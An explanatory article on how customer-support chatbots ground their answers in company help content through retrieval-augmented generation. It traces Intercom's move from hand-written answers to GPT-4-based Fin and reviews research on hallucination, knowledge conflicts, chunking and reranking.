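# Retrieval-augmented generation in customer-support AI: how answers are grounded in company content, and why this became standard after GPT-4

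## Support chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation: the background

A customer-support chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in a chat window, usually on a company's website or in its app. Older bots show menus or send answers that staff wrote beforehand. Newer ones write a new answer to each question, and most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a body of text for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. In customer support, that text is the company's knowledge base, meaning the help articles, policies and product pages that the bot may search.

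The commercial case for support chatbots is that they can shorten the time customers wait for help. In a 2023 interview with Asplund, *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, Des Traynor, a co-founder of the support-software company, explained that the wait is roughly the number of incoming conversations multiplied by the average time each one takes, divided by the number of support workers. Software that helps workers reply faster shortens each conversation, while a bot that resolves the question leaves workers with fewer conversations to handle. Intercom's 2026 survey, which appears in Fin's *How AI Agents Use NLP and RAG*, found that 82% of senior leaders had invested in AI for customer service in the previous year, but only 10% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These are a vendor's figures, since Fin is Intercom's own bot.

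### Menus, matched answers and written answers

Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, sorted support bots into three generations in the same interview. The first is a phone tree inside a chat window. The bot asks whether the customer wants sales or support, a call or a demonstration, and each choice opens the next list. Designers fix every path in advance, so the bot's replies are predictable, but it can't help a customer whose problem isn't on the menu. McCabe thought menus were worthwhile for companies that handle a huge volume of very similar problems, such as food delivery companies, where by his rough figure about 16 problems account for 87% of support requests.

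Some early bots let the customer type freely and applied rules of the form "if the customer writes X, reply Y". Fergal Reid, who led Intercom's machine-learning team, said in a conversation published by Intercom that matching keywords to a bank of answers had been easy for about 30 years, but that writing the rules starts to resemble programming once a bot covers 10 or 20 topics.

Intercom's Resolution Bot, which launched in 2018 as Answer Bot and was renamed about two years later, belongs to the second generation. According to Intercom's *Introducing Answer Bot*, staff chose which questions to cover, wrote an answer to each, and supplied examples of real customer messages. The bot then used machine learning to check whether a new message was similar enough to the examples to send the matching answer, so customers read only text that a person had approved. Intercom's team defended this design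 on Matt Hodges's Product Hunt page, writing that machine learning was not yet reliable enough to generate answers unaided. Zendesk, a rival vendor, automated less. Its bot suggested up to three help articles for the customer to read, then asked whether they had solved the problem.

Supplying the examples turned out to be hard. Reid's team found that support managers could name their common questions but could not list the ways customers phrase them. For instance, "my account is locked, and I can't spend any money" may be a question about a credit card. Intercom's *The 100 answer challenge* describes how the company's own support staff tried to write 100 answers. They began from intuition and missed questions that seemed too obvious to them, such as where to find closed conversations. The team reached its target, within two weeks, only after analysts had grouped past conversations by topic.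 The answers then needed repairs, because one about creating messages might be triggered by a question about creating users. Adding "How do I?" beside "Can I?" did not improve the matching, but adding "teammate" beside "admin" did.

Intercom reported that the bot resolved an average of 33% of common questions, which is not the same as 33% of all conversations. McCabe said the rate reached up to 50% for companies that had spent a great deal of time setting it up. Intercom counted a question as resolved when the customer pressed a button marked "That helped!" or left after receiving an answer, so the count could include customers who had silently given up. Any resolution rate, the share of conversations a bot finishes without a human, depends on how resolutions are counted.

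Fin, which Intercom announced in 2023 after GPT-4 proved less prone than GPT-3.5 to making things up, belongs to the third generation. It takes in the company's existing help articles, and a language model rephrases the relevant part as a reply. The company therefore doesn't have to write a list of questions and answers by hand, and a change to an article changes the bot's answers almost immediately. Intercom's *Introducing Fin* acknowledged that Fin might send an incorrect answer where Resolution Bot might send an irrelevant one. Customers can usually tell when an answer is irrelevant, but an incorrect answer to their question may look perfectly good. Traynor called such replies "dark matter" because the customer does not know the reply is wrong and the business may never learn that the conversation took place.

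### What a language model absorbs and what it is given

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Training adjusts its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit an enormous collection of writing. To answer a question, the model predicts one word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

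Next-word training does not label statements as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model is trained only on examples of fluent text and learns to produce more of it. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this contrast into a lower bound on errors. In a simplified setting, a model that has had only next-word training should produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate at least equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

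A shop's refund period is an arbitrary number that differs from shop to shop, may appear on only a page or two, and can change after a model's training has ended. But the model's training data includes many refund policies, so it can write a convincing one for any shop.

Later stages of training try to correct such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by encouraging models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% correct against 22%, but it made almost three times as many errors. It answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined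 52%.

A penalty for errors gives a model reason to decline when it is unsure. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L, and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p scores p − L(1 − p) on average by answering, which exceeds zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 about such penalties, and at L = 3 and L = 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. For a company that must honour or retract a mistaken refund promise, L is well above zero.

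The wording of an answer does not reliably show when a model is guessing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main reference removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". When the reference was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise almost always answered as if the question were complete. Customers leave out the same sort of detail when they type "can I still return it?". The error rates do not carry over to support bots, because the models had no documents to consult and many of the questions were hard, but the finding about tone gives customers little reason to trust a reply because it sounds confident.

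Besides what it absorbed in training, a model can draw on text supplied with the question, without any change to its parameters. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* compares answering from training alone to a closed-book exam, and answering with supplied text to an open-book exam. A model given the shop's returns article no longer has to reconstruct the refund period from its training.

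A language model can make mistakes about text it has been given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. For a support bot, then, the most useful test compares each answer with the text the bot was working from. A hallucination is a statement by a model that its sources do not support. In customer support, those sources are normally the retrieved passages, the short pieces of documents that the search returned. An answer is grounded if those passages support every factual statement in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the returns article is out of date, for example, a bot may repeat it accurately and still mislead the customer.

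### Where RAG comes from

Software that answers questions from stored text dates back at least to the early 1970s. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University, coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Patrick Lewis later apologised for the acronym, RAG. He told Merritt (2023), in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, that the team had always planned to find a nicer name but had no better idea when they wrote the paper.

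Lewis and colleagues gave their system two kinds of memory. The first, which they called parametric, was what a language model with 400 million parameters had learned in training. The second was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They searched these passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A model produces the embeddings so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, a refund question might become (0.9, 0.1), a passage on refunds (0.8, 0.2) and a passage on delivery times (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the refund passage a score of 0.74 and the delivery passage 0.18, so the search returns the refund passage first, even if it shares few words with the question.

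What set the 2020 system apart was that its authors trained the search and the writer together. In one version, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight the search gives to passage z for question x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the writer produces answer y after reading that passage. Suppose two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the writer would produce the correct answer with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second. The total probability of the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Training tries to raise that total, either by improving the writer or by shifting weight towards the first passage, so nobody has to label the right passage. Training adjusted only the writer and the part that turns questions into embeddings. The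 passages' embeddings stayed fixed, because recomputing 21 million of them during training would have taken a lot of computation.

In 452 comparisons, human judges found the RAG system's output more factual than that of the same language model without search 42.7% of the time, and less factual 7.1% of the time. A second experiment is more relevant to customer support because it showed that replacing the documents could change the answers without retraining, which is what a company needs when its policy changes. The researchers listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, then asked who held each post while the system searched either the 2016 or the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the copy matched the year in question, and 12% or less when it didn't.

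In a 2020 test on general-knowledge questions, a retrieval-augmented system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because the model that wrote the answers could fall back on its training. This counted in the system's favour, but the same behaviour would worry a support manager. If a company's returns article left out a detail, a support bot could supply one from another shop's policy.

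Most support bots described as using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) no longer train the search system and the language model together, as the original method did. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the form common today. Software splits the documents into passages, an embedding model converts them into lists of numbers, and a database stores the lists. When a question arrives, the system finds the closest passages and inserts them into the language model's input. The language model takes no part in the search. In a newer variant, agentic RAG, the model chooses what to search for and which search tools to use. Companies can build a bot from ready-made parts without training anything, and can replace one part without changing the others. However, bad answers are no longer used to improve the search through training,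 so someone has to find out which part failed.

### A refund question from start to finish

Suppose a customer of an online shop has been asking about a pair of headphones and then types, "Can I still get a refund after 30 days?" The shop's returns article allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and, after that, only for faulty items. Before any customer asks a question, the software splits this article and the rest of the knowledge base into passages and stores an embedding of each.

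The bot first turns the message into a good search. The customer's message doesn't mention headphones, so a language model may use the earlier conversation to rewrite it as "refund for headphones more than 30 days after delivery". According to Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, the bot also screens out requests it should not answer at this stage, and checks whether staff have already written an answer to exactly this question. Hand-written answers, used in the Resolution Bot era, therefore remain as exceptions that take priority over generated ones.

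The search then returns perhaps a dozen passages. Some concern the 30-day rule, some the warranty, and some how long a refund takes to reach a bank account. The last group uses similar words but does not help. A reranker, a slower and more accurate model, puts the most useful passages first. Intercom now runs its own models for search, reranking and writing, according to Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*.

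Next, the language model receives the question, the best passages and the company's instructions for every conversation, such as what topics to cover, what tone to take and when to call a human. It writes that the shop refunds purchases after 30 days only if the item is faulty, and links to the returns article so the customer can check.

Before the customer sees this reply, a further check compares it with the question and the passages. If the model had added an offer of store credit, the check should catch it, since no passage mentions store credit. The bot can then try again or hold the answer back. If the knowledge base contained no returns article, the bot should decline, meaning it tells the customer that the available content does not answer the question, and offer a handover to a human support worker. Sometimes it is more helpful to ask the customer a question. Here the bot could ask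 whether the headphones are faulty, because the refund depends on that under the shop's rule.

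## Why answering from retrieved text became workable with GPT-4

A bot like the one in the refund example needs a language model that follows the returns article even where the article differs from what the model learned in training, and that declines when the search finds nothing that answers the question. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested both abilities and found that many models were poor at one or the other. Intercom was trying to build a support bot in the same period but did not offer one to customers until it had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The tested models are now several generations old, but their results help explain why Intercom waited and then moved quickly.

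### When the passage disagrees with the model's training

A language model predicts each word from its trained parameters and the retrieved passage together, with no separate step to compare the two. Suppose a shop's returns article allows 45 days, while most refund policies in the training data allow 30. The parameters raise the probability of "30", the article raises the probability of "45", and the answer gives whichever number ends up more probable. Next-word training alone does not teach the model to treat the article as authoritative. An instruction to use only the article, or further training, can make "45" the more probable answer, but the parameters still affect every prediction.

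Language models contain attention heads, small components that carry information from one word of a text to another. According to *Memory vs. Context* (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads push the prediction towards the supplied text and others towards what the model memorised. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can swap these roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model follow the supplied text.

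Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured the contest from outside, by editing the passages. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in the passage with another, usually of the same kind. One passage then stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and a model that was using the passage would have answered Taiwan. Theirs answered Germany. They scored each model with a memorisation ratio:

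M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of edited questions on which the model still gave the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gave the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29.

The main model in the experiment was T5, a Google language model that many question-answering systems of the time used to read passages. After training on Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into a search engine, T5 ignored the edited passage and returned the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set drawn from news articles, the figure reached 75%. The rate of returning the original answer also rose with size across four versions of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, so larger models looked likely to make the problem worse.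 T5 also often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. A support bot with this fault might quote a refund period that appears in no policy.

T5 was usually less confident when the passage had changed, so a system could have declined many of these questions. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that this would replace wrong answers with no answers, and the model would still ignore the passage. They instead added edited passages to the training data, which cut the reliance on memorised answers to negligible levels. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) reports a similar weakness in T5 and in PaLM, a larger Google model. Larger models did no better in that study either, and it also proposed extra training, on altered and irrelevant passages.

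The evidence from these years was mixed. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models only rarely fell back on memorised answers, in experiments that used popular benchmarks and short answers copied from a passage. The researchers did not expect this result to hold where the search worked much less well, or for models that had absorbed far more in training, such as GPT-3.

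By 2023 at least one widely used model had come to follow supplied text closely, even when the text was wrong. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a model of the kind behind ChatGPT, answered 89% of their English questions correctly unaided. When they supplied passages containing planted false answers, its accuracy fell to 9%. Their instructions warned that the passages might contain errors, but the model pointed one out in only 8% of cases. This tendency is alarming in a system that searches the open web, but mostly welcome in customer support, where a bot should repeat the company's policy even if the policy is unusual.

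Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, identified what determined whether a model relied on a supplied passage or its own knowledge. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first with no text and then with a passage that contained the answer. They also altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts and recorded whether each model gave the passage's answer or its own. When a model's word probabilities were available, they used them to measure its confidence in the answer it had given without a passage.

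The more confident the model was in its own answer, the less often it adopted the answer in the passage. Straight lines fitted to each set of results had slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model that was 90% confident would follow the passage about 18 percentage points less often than one that was 50% confident.

The further a passage's answer was from the model's own, the less likely the model was to follow it. Without a passage, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 when the passage gave 30, and to 45 when the passage gave 45. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300, it went back to 20. By the same pattern, a support bot would probably have correctly quoted a shop's 45-day return period even if rivals allowed 30 days, but if the shop allowed ten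 years, the bot might have given a more typical period.

The news questions probably best indicate how the models would handle company content, since the models could not have learned most of the answers in training. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without a passage and 97.1% with the right one, and its confidence had comparatively little effect on whether it used the text. Across all six subjects, a correct passage raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1% and GPT-3.5's from 34.4% to 87.9%.

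The table below shows how often each model followed the passage when the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong (middle column), and when the reverse was true (last column).

| Model | Followed a correct passage | Followed a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
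| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

Wu and colleagues treated a high figure in the last column as a fault, and by that standard Claude Opus did best. A support manager might rank the models differently. The company sets its own refund period, so a bot that overrules the returns article because the number seems unlikely is wrong unless the article contains a mistake. The researchers also tried a correction that kept the model's own answer whenever the model was relatively more confident without the passage. It raised GPT-4o's overall score from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it is a poor trade for a support bot because their measure of how often the model held on to a wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

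The wording of the instructions also mattered. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told the model to use only the passage, with a loose one that invited its "reasonable judgment". Under the loose prompt, the model followed the passage less often, and its confidence in its own answer had more influence. A company could therefore use a strict prompt to make a model rely more on the company's articles, though GPT-3.5 still missed the answer in about one in eight cases where the passage contained it.

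### When the passages do not contain the answer

Sticking to the retrieved passages does not help if they do not answer the question, either because the company has not written the relevant article or because the search failed to find it. The bot should then decline to answer, but language models tend to guess, a tendency Kalai and colleagues traced to the way tests award points.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when they lack the information. They built 600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from news too recent for the models to have learned. For this test, they gave each model five passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, along with the exact sentence to write if the passages were insufficient. In English, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote that sentence 24.7% of the time. When the researchers used ChatGPT to detect declining in any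 wording, the figure rose to 45%, the highest of the six models tested, so even the best model answered more than half the time.

The gap between 24.7% and 45% would have been a practical problem for anyone building a support bot, because the software has to recognise that the model has declined before it can hand the conversation to a person. A program that watched for the agreed sentence would have missed nearly half of the times the model declined. In Chinese, where the figures were 5.3% and 43.3%, it would have missed most of them.

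Chen and colleagues argued that it is harder for a model to decline to answer with retrieved documents than with none, because related passages contain something that looks like an answer. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, one of the smaller models, ChatGLM2-6B, used figures from the 2018 Games and named Germany. A support bot makes the same mistake if it uses an article about the premium plan to tell a customer whether the basic plan includes phone support.

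Irrelevant passages reduced accuracy even when one of the five contained the answer. gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 96.3% when every passage contained the answer to 76% when only one did. Questions that needed facts from more than one document were even harder, with 55% correct in English without any irrelevant text. Some models answered only half of a question or gave the same answer to both halves.

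In 2023, GPT-3.5 generally used an answer that was in the retrieved text, even a false one, but it could not be relied on to decline when the text contained no answer. Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so the evidence that it was better at declining has to come from other sources.

### Intercom's trials, from GPT-3 to Fin

In a 2023 talk, *Building products in the Age of AI*, Reid recalled that Intercom was an early tester of GPT-3 about two years earlier and did not think it was ready. Traynor told Asplund that the company built a chatbot on GPT-3 and found that it hallucinated.

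OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, along with a GPT-3.5 model that other companies could build on. By 5 December Intercom had picked its first features, and answering customers was not among them. Reid's rule was to start with tasks that the model usually got right without special work and where a mistake would do little harm. Drafting a summary of a conversation met both conditions, because support workers already had to write one before passing the conversation to a colleague and could correct the draft. About a year and a half earlier, Intercom had tried to build the same feature with T5 and similar models but gave up.

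Another early feature turned a worker's shorthand into a full reply. According to Intercom's *Our grand experiment with GPT and generative AI*, an interview with Reid from early 2023, it worked very well when general information from the internet was enough, as with instructions for resetting a phone. When the reply depended on how a particular business did things, the model could invent details that the worker then had to delete. The feature did not yet draw on help articles, so the model had only its training and the shorthand to work from. Reid also said his team had promising prototypes of a bot for customers but did not know whether hallucinations were rare enough to release one.

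The team then got early access to GPT-4. In Intercom's *Conversation starter*, the interview that accompanied the announcement of Fin, Reid said the team had never managed to get GPT-3.5 "to know when it doesn't know something", and that it made up an answer when it lacked one. He said GPT-4 was much more likely to respond that it did not know, and estimated that it made up answers "maybe 10 times less, something like that".

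This was an impression from informal tests. The team had refined its benchmarks for Resolution Bot, Intercom's earlier product, over years, but for the new models it had a spreadsheet of awkward cases. Some were questions that no article covered, and others resembled a question that an article did cover without being the same. The cases were well chosen, since gpt-3.5-turbo failed under these conditions in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. But Reid gave no count of questions or errors, and he was careful to call the figure approximate. Intercom was less careful in the list of takeaways it printed above the interview, where it wrote that it had reduced hallucinations "by about 10x".

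Traynor remembered a more gradual change. He told Asplund that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been a "step change", after which Intercom seemed able to contain the bot, although "there were still leaks" and it could be drawn into subjects outside its expertise. Intercom also worried about off-topic replies, even if they were not false, such as political opinions or remarks about the weather. With GPT-4, Traynor said, the bot could answer directly when it was confident, flag answers it was unsure of, and otherwise say that it did not know and pass the conversation to a person.

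The two accounts can both be true. Reid was describing the failure that kept the product from release, while Traynor was describing how far the company had already come. If Traynor was right, GPT-4 closed the last part of a gap that GPT-3.5 Turbo had narrowed, and a later version of GPT-3.5 or a rival model might have closed it too. Jordan Neill, a senior engineering manager at Intercom, gave an account closer to Reid's. In OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), he said that GPT-3.5 had shown "glimpses of magic" but was not reliable enough to trust with customers. His account appeared two years later, and OpenAI, which published it, supplied both models.

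Intercom announced Fin in March 2023, tested it with a limited group, and made it generally available in June. Reid's team combined GPT-4 with software that divided the work among separate prompts, including prompts to get the customer to ask a question, clarify a vague question, and check whether the customer had received a full answer. Intercom did not publish a comparison of Fin running on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, so it is hard to say how much of Fin's reliability came from the model rather than the software around it.

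Reid said that the first version still sometimes took a list in an article to be complete when it was not. Traynor gave the example of an article that mentions two or three situations in which the company will not refund a payment. The bot might wrongly infer from this that there are no others and tell a customer in some other situation that a refund is available. Intercom also warned at launch that replies could take 10 seconds or more, and that some businesses might prefer to wait if they could not accept any risk of a wrong answer.

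### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the nearest thing to a formal test of the change. It covers two kinds of hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. A closed-domain hallucination is a statement the model adds that isn't in the supplied text, after being told to use only that text. The closed-domain test is very close to what a support bot has to do. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

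OpenAI reported a 29-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the closed-domain test without giving either model's score, so the relative improvement is unclear. Suppose the score is the share of answers free of invented material. If GPT-3.5 had invented something in 32% of its answers, GPT-4 would have done so in 3%, which is about the tenfold drop that Reid described. If GPT-3.5's rate had been 60%, GPT-4's would have been 31%, or roughly half. OpenAI also designed the test itself and used GPT-4 as one of the graders, along with people. The figures support Intercom's impression that the improvement was large, and larger for supplied text than for general knowledge, but they cannot confirm the factor of ten.

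Other OpenAI results suggest that the gain came at least partly from the training that follows next-word prediction. On TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model can tell true statements from tempting falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after next-word training. It was much better after people rated its answers and further training adjusted it towards the ones they preferred. OpenAI also used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 specifically against hallucination. This fits the T5 experiments, in which larger models did worse until further training corrected the problem. However, TruthfulQA tests general knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about answering from supplied text.

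GPT-4's confidence in an answer to a multiple-choice question was a good guide to whether the answer was correct before the later training, but a much poorer one afterwards. This made the finished model less suitable than the unfinished one for a developer who wanted a bot to decline whenever the model's own probabilities were low.

GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at doing what people asked. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts that users had sent to its products and asked human raters which model's response was closer to what the user would have wanted, without telling them which model wrote which. The raters preferred GPT-4's response for 70.2% of the prompts. This is only a broad measure of how well GPT-4 follows instructions, because the prompts were not specific to customer support and few are likely to have told the model to keep to a document.

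### Using the model to read and not to remember

Based on the trials, Reid advised companies to build on a large language model's reasoning and to avoid relying on its stored facts as far as they could. In his talk he described the model as a database and a reasoning engine that training had bundled together almost by accident. The database is the facts the model absorbed, which are approximate and out of date. The reasoning engine is its ability to make sense of a text and a question.

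As an example of the unreliable half, he cited a biography GPT-4 had written of him, which mentioned a real paper of his and mixed accurate details with invented ones. Intercom had judged the same model trustworthy enough for Fin, but Fin's task was different. A model asked only who was president of the United States in 1902 relies on its memory. If it is also given an article about presidents, it can use the article to answer, as in the open-book exam that IBM Research described.

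The models of 2023 could take in only some thousands of words at a time, so a whole knowledge base would not fit and the search had to pick out a shortlist of passages first.

The division is a good guide to design, but the experiments show that it is not a clean one. A model's absorbed facts cannot be turned off, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues they still affected the answer when the model was confident or the passage was surprising. In Traynor's refund example, the bot used only the article but reasoned badly about it. Reid described the bot as constrained rather than infallible.

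### Why the method spread

Better models are one explanation for why support bots that answer from retrieved text became standard after 2023. Several others are also plausible, and Intercom itself has mentioned nearly all of them.

The reason Intercom stressed most for tying answers to company content was control over what the bot says. Fin was meant to refuse a question such as who the 22nd president was, because it was there to answer questions about one business. Companies did not want a bot repeating things it had learned from the internet, even if they were true. But the older bots offered more control than this, since customers saw only text that staff had approved. So control explains why companies that wanted their own ChatGPT tied it to their articles, but not why they did so in 2023.

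Instant updating also predates GPT-4. Lewis and colleagues showed in 2020, three years before Fin, that replacing the documents changes the answers. This gave retrieval an advantage over fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own material. Reid said in early 2023 that fine-tuning the new models was not really possible yet, and that even if it were, it would probably not make them reliable on a single business.

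Linked sources helped make errors tolerable. Fin always linked to the article behind its answer so that customers could check it. Some customers will not click, though, and those who do may still accept the bot's misreading of a list if the article looks relevant. Links also did not depend on GPT-4, since software can attach them to answers from any model, including GPT-3.5.

The saving in set-up work was new, and it was probably the main reason the method spread from a few companies to many. Reid said that many customers never finished the preparation that Resolution Bot required, whereas Fin took in an existing help centre within minutes. Traynor spoke of resolution rates from 30% up to 75–78% among companies that already had articles, by Intercom's own count. Some of the work had moved to editing articles, though. When the interviewer asked what to do about a poor answer, Reid advised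 making the article clearer, and he said that developing the bot had revealed many ambiguous ones.

Price is a weaker explanation for 2023, because GPT-4 was expensive. According to Asplund, Intercom first charged $1.90 per resolution and later cut this to $0.99. McCabe said that Intercom was selling Fin at roughly what it cost to run. Some customers were paying $10 to $15 for each resolution by a human, so Fin was cheap compared with staff, even though the model was expensive compared with other software. Other customers objected to paying almost $2 per resolution for software. Falling prices may well have helped the method spread later. For example, GPT-4.1 cost 20% less than GPT-4o on Intercom's tasks in 2025.

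ChatGPT also created demand. Traynor said customers had asked for a support bot of this kind almost every day since ChatGPT's release, more than three months before Intercom had a model it trusted. Low set-up costs and eager customers would have favoured a bot built on GPT-3.5 just as much, but Intercom held back its prototypes because of hallucinations. The improvement in the model therefore decided when Intercom's bot appeared, while the other advantages explain why so many companies wanted it.

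It is less certain how far this holds for other companies. Intercom sells a bot built on GPT-4, so it had an interest in presenting that model as the turning point. Chen and colleagues give its account some independent support. They tested six models from several developers, and each declined to answer less than half the times it should have. This shows that the obstacle was general, but not that only GPT-4 could remove it. Traynor told Asplund in 2023 that OpenAI seemed to be leading and that searching for the perfect model would be premature. He added that Intercom also used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because some businesses cared more about price or speed than accuracy. McCabe said that the company had built trial versions of Fin on several models and might eventually run its own model, as it now does.

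## Preparing and searching the company's content

By 2023 language models had become good enough at using supplied text that a support bot's answers depended heavily on which text it received. Reid told the podcast Chain of Thought that Fin's resolution rate had risen from 30% to nearly 70%, and that most of the gain came from better rerankers, search models and question rewriting. Reid led the work and was recalling it, but Intercom has also published some of the experiments behind it. The search can only find what the company has written, so the work starts with the articles.

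### Splitting articles into passages

A single embedding represents a long article poorly if the article covers several subjects, so the software first splits it into passages. Fin's passages contain about 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Intercom's *Using LLMs as a Reranker for RAG* (2025). *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (Medrano, Verma and Chhabra, 2026) describes a test at the computer maker Dell that used 512-token passages. There is no agreed best length. Intercom's *Do you really need a Vector Search Database?* (2025) reports that the company had about 600 million embeddings, twice its stated working scale, because its engineers were continually trying other embedding models and ways of splitting articles.

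Cutting an article in the wrong place can produce a wrong answer from correct content. Suppose the shop's returns article is cut between the sentence that allows refunds within 30 days and the sentence that allows later refunds for faulty items. A search about refunds may return only the first passage, and the bot then refuses a late refund for faulty headphones. Checking the answer against the retrieved passage will not catch the error, because that passage supports the refusal. A cut can also separate a statement from the product it describes. "Phone support is included" is true of the premium plan, but the plan's name may be in a heading that ended up in the previous passage.

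Even when articles are split well, a single passage may not be enough to answer a question. *WixQA* (2025), a public test built on 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix, includes a set of expert-written answers, 27% of which draw on more than one article. About a third of the Wix articles are feature requests, which describe things the product cannot do. These articles closely match questions about how to use the missing features. If a bot retrieves one passage and the sentence saying that Wix lacks the feature is in another, it may write instructions for something that does not exist.

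The text that the software embeds matters as much as where it splits documents. Elastic, which makes search software, described the early faults of its GPT-4 support assistant in *GenAI for customer support*. The assistant searched more than 300,000 documents, partly through embeddings of their titles and summaries, but the "summary" of each product page was only the page's opening characters. Elastic's engineers had GPT-4 write a one-line description, a proper summary, some tags and a list of questions answered by each page, then added these to the search. The list of questions helps because customers' messages resemble questions more than documentation.

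### Old, duplicate and contradictory articles

When a policy changes, the old version often remains in an announcement or a second article that nobody updated. The two versions use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are similar and the search is likely to return both.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rerankers could pick out the passage with current information. It used facts that had changed between revisions of Wikipedia pages, such as which football club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, and asked 7,316 questions about the current facts. Each question came with one passage that answered it and 50 that were either out of date or current but about something else. All the passages were dated. On a scale where always putting the right passage first scores 100 and always putting it second scores 50, the best of 19 rerankers scored 66.

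When a reranker placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was out of date 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the question. That share partly reflects the mix of passages, since any reranker would pick mostly outdated wrong passages if most of the text were old. Still, none of the 19 rerankers reliably put the current passage first, even with the date attached.

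Favouring newer text is a risky remedy. In the same experiments, one method designed to prefer recent passages raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered it on stable facts from 61 to 40. An and colleagues did better by rewording the reranker's instructions, which gave 79 on changing facts and 59 on stable ones. A company that owns its articles can more simply remove the old version from the search.

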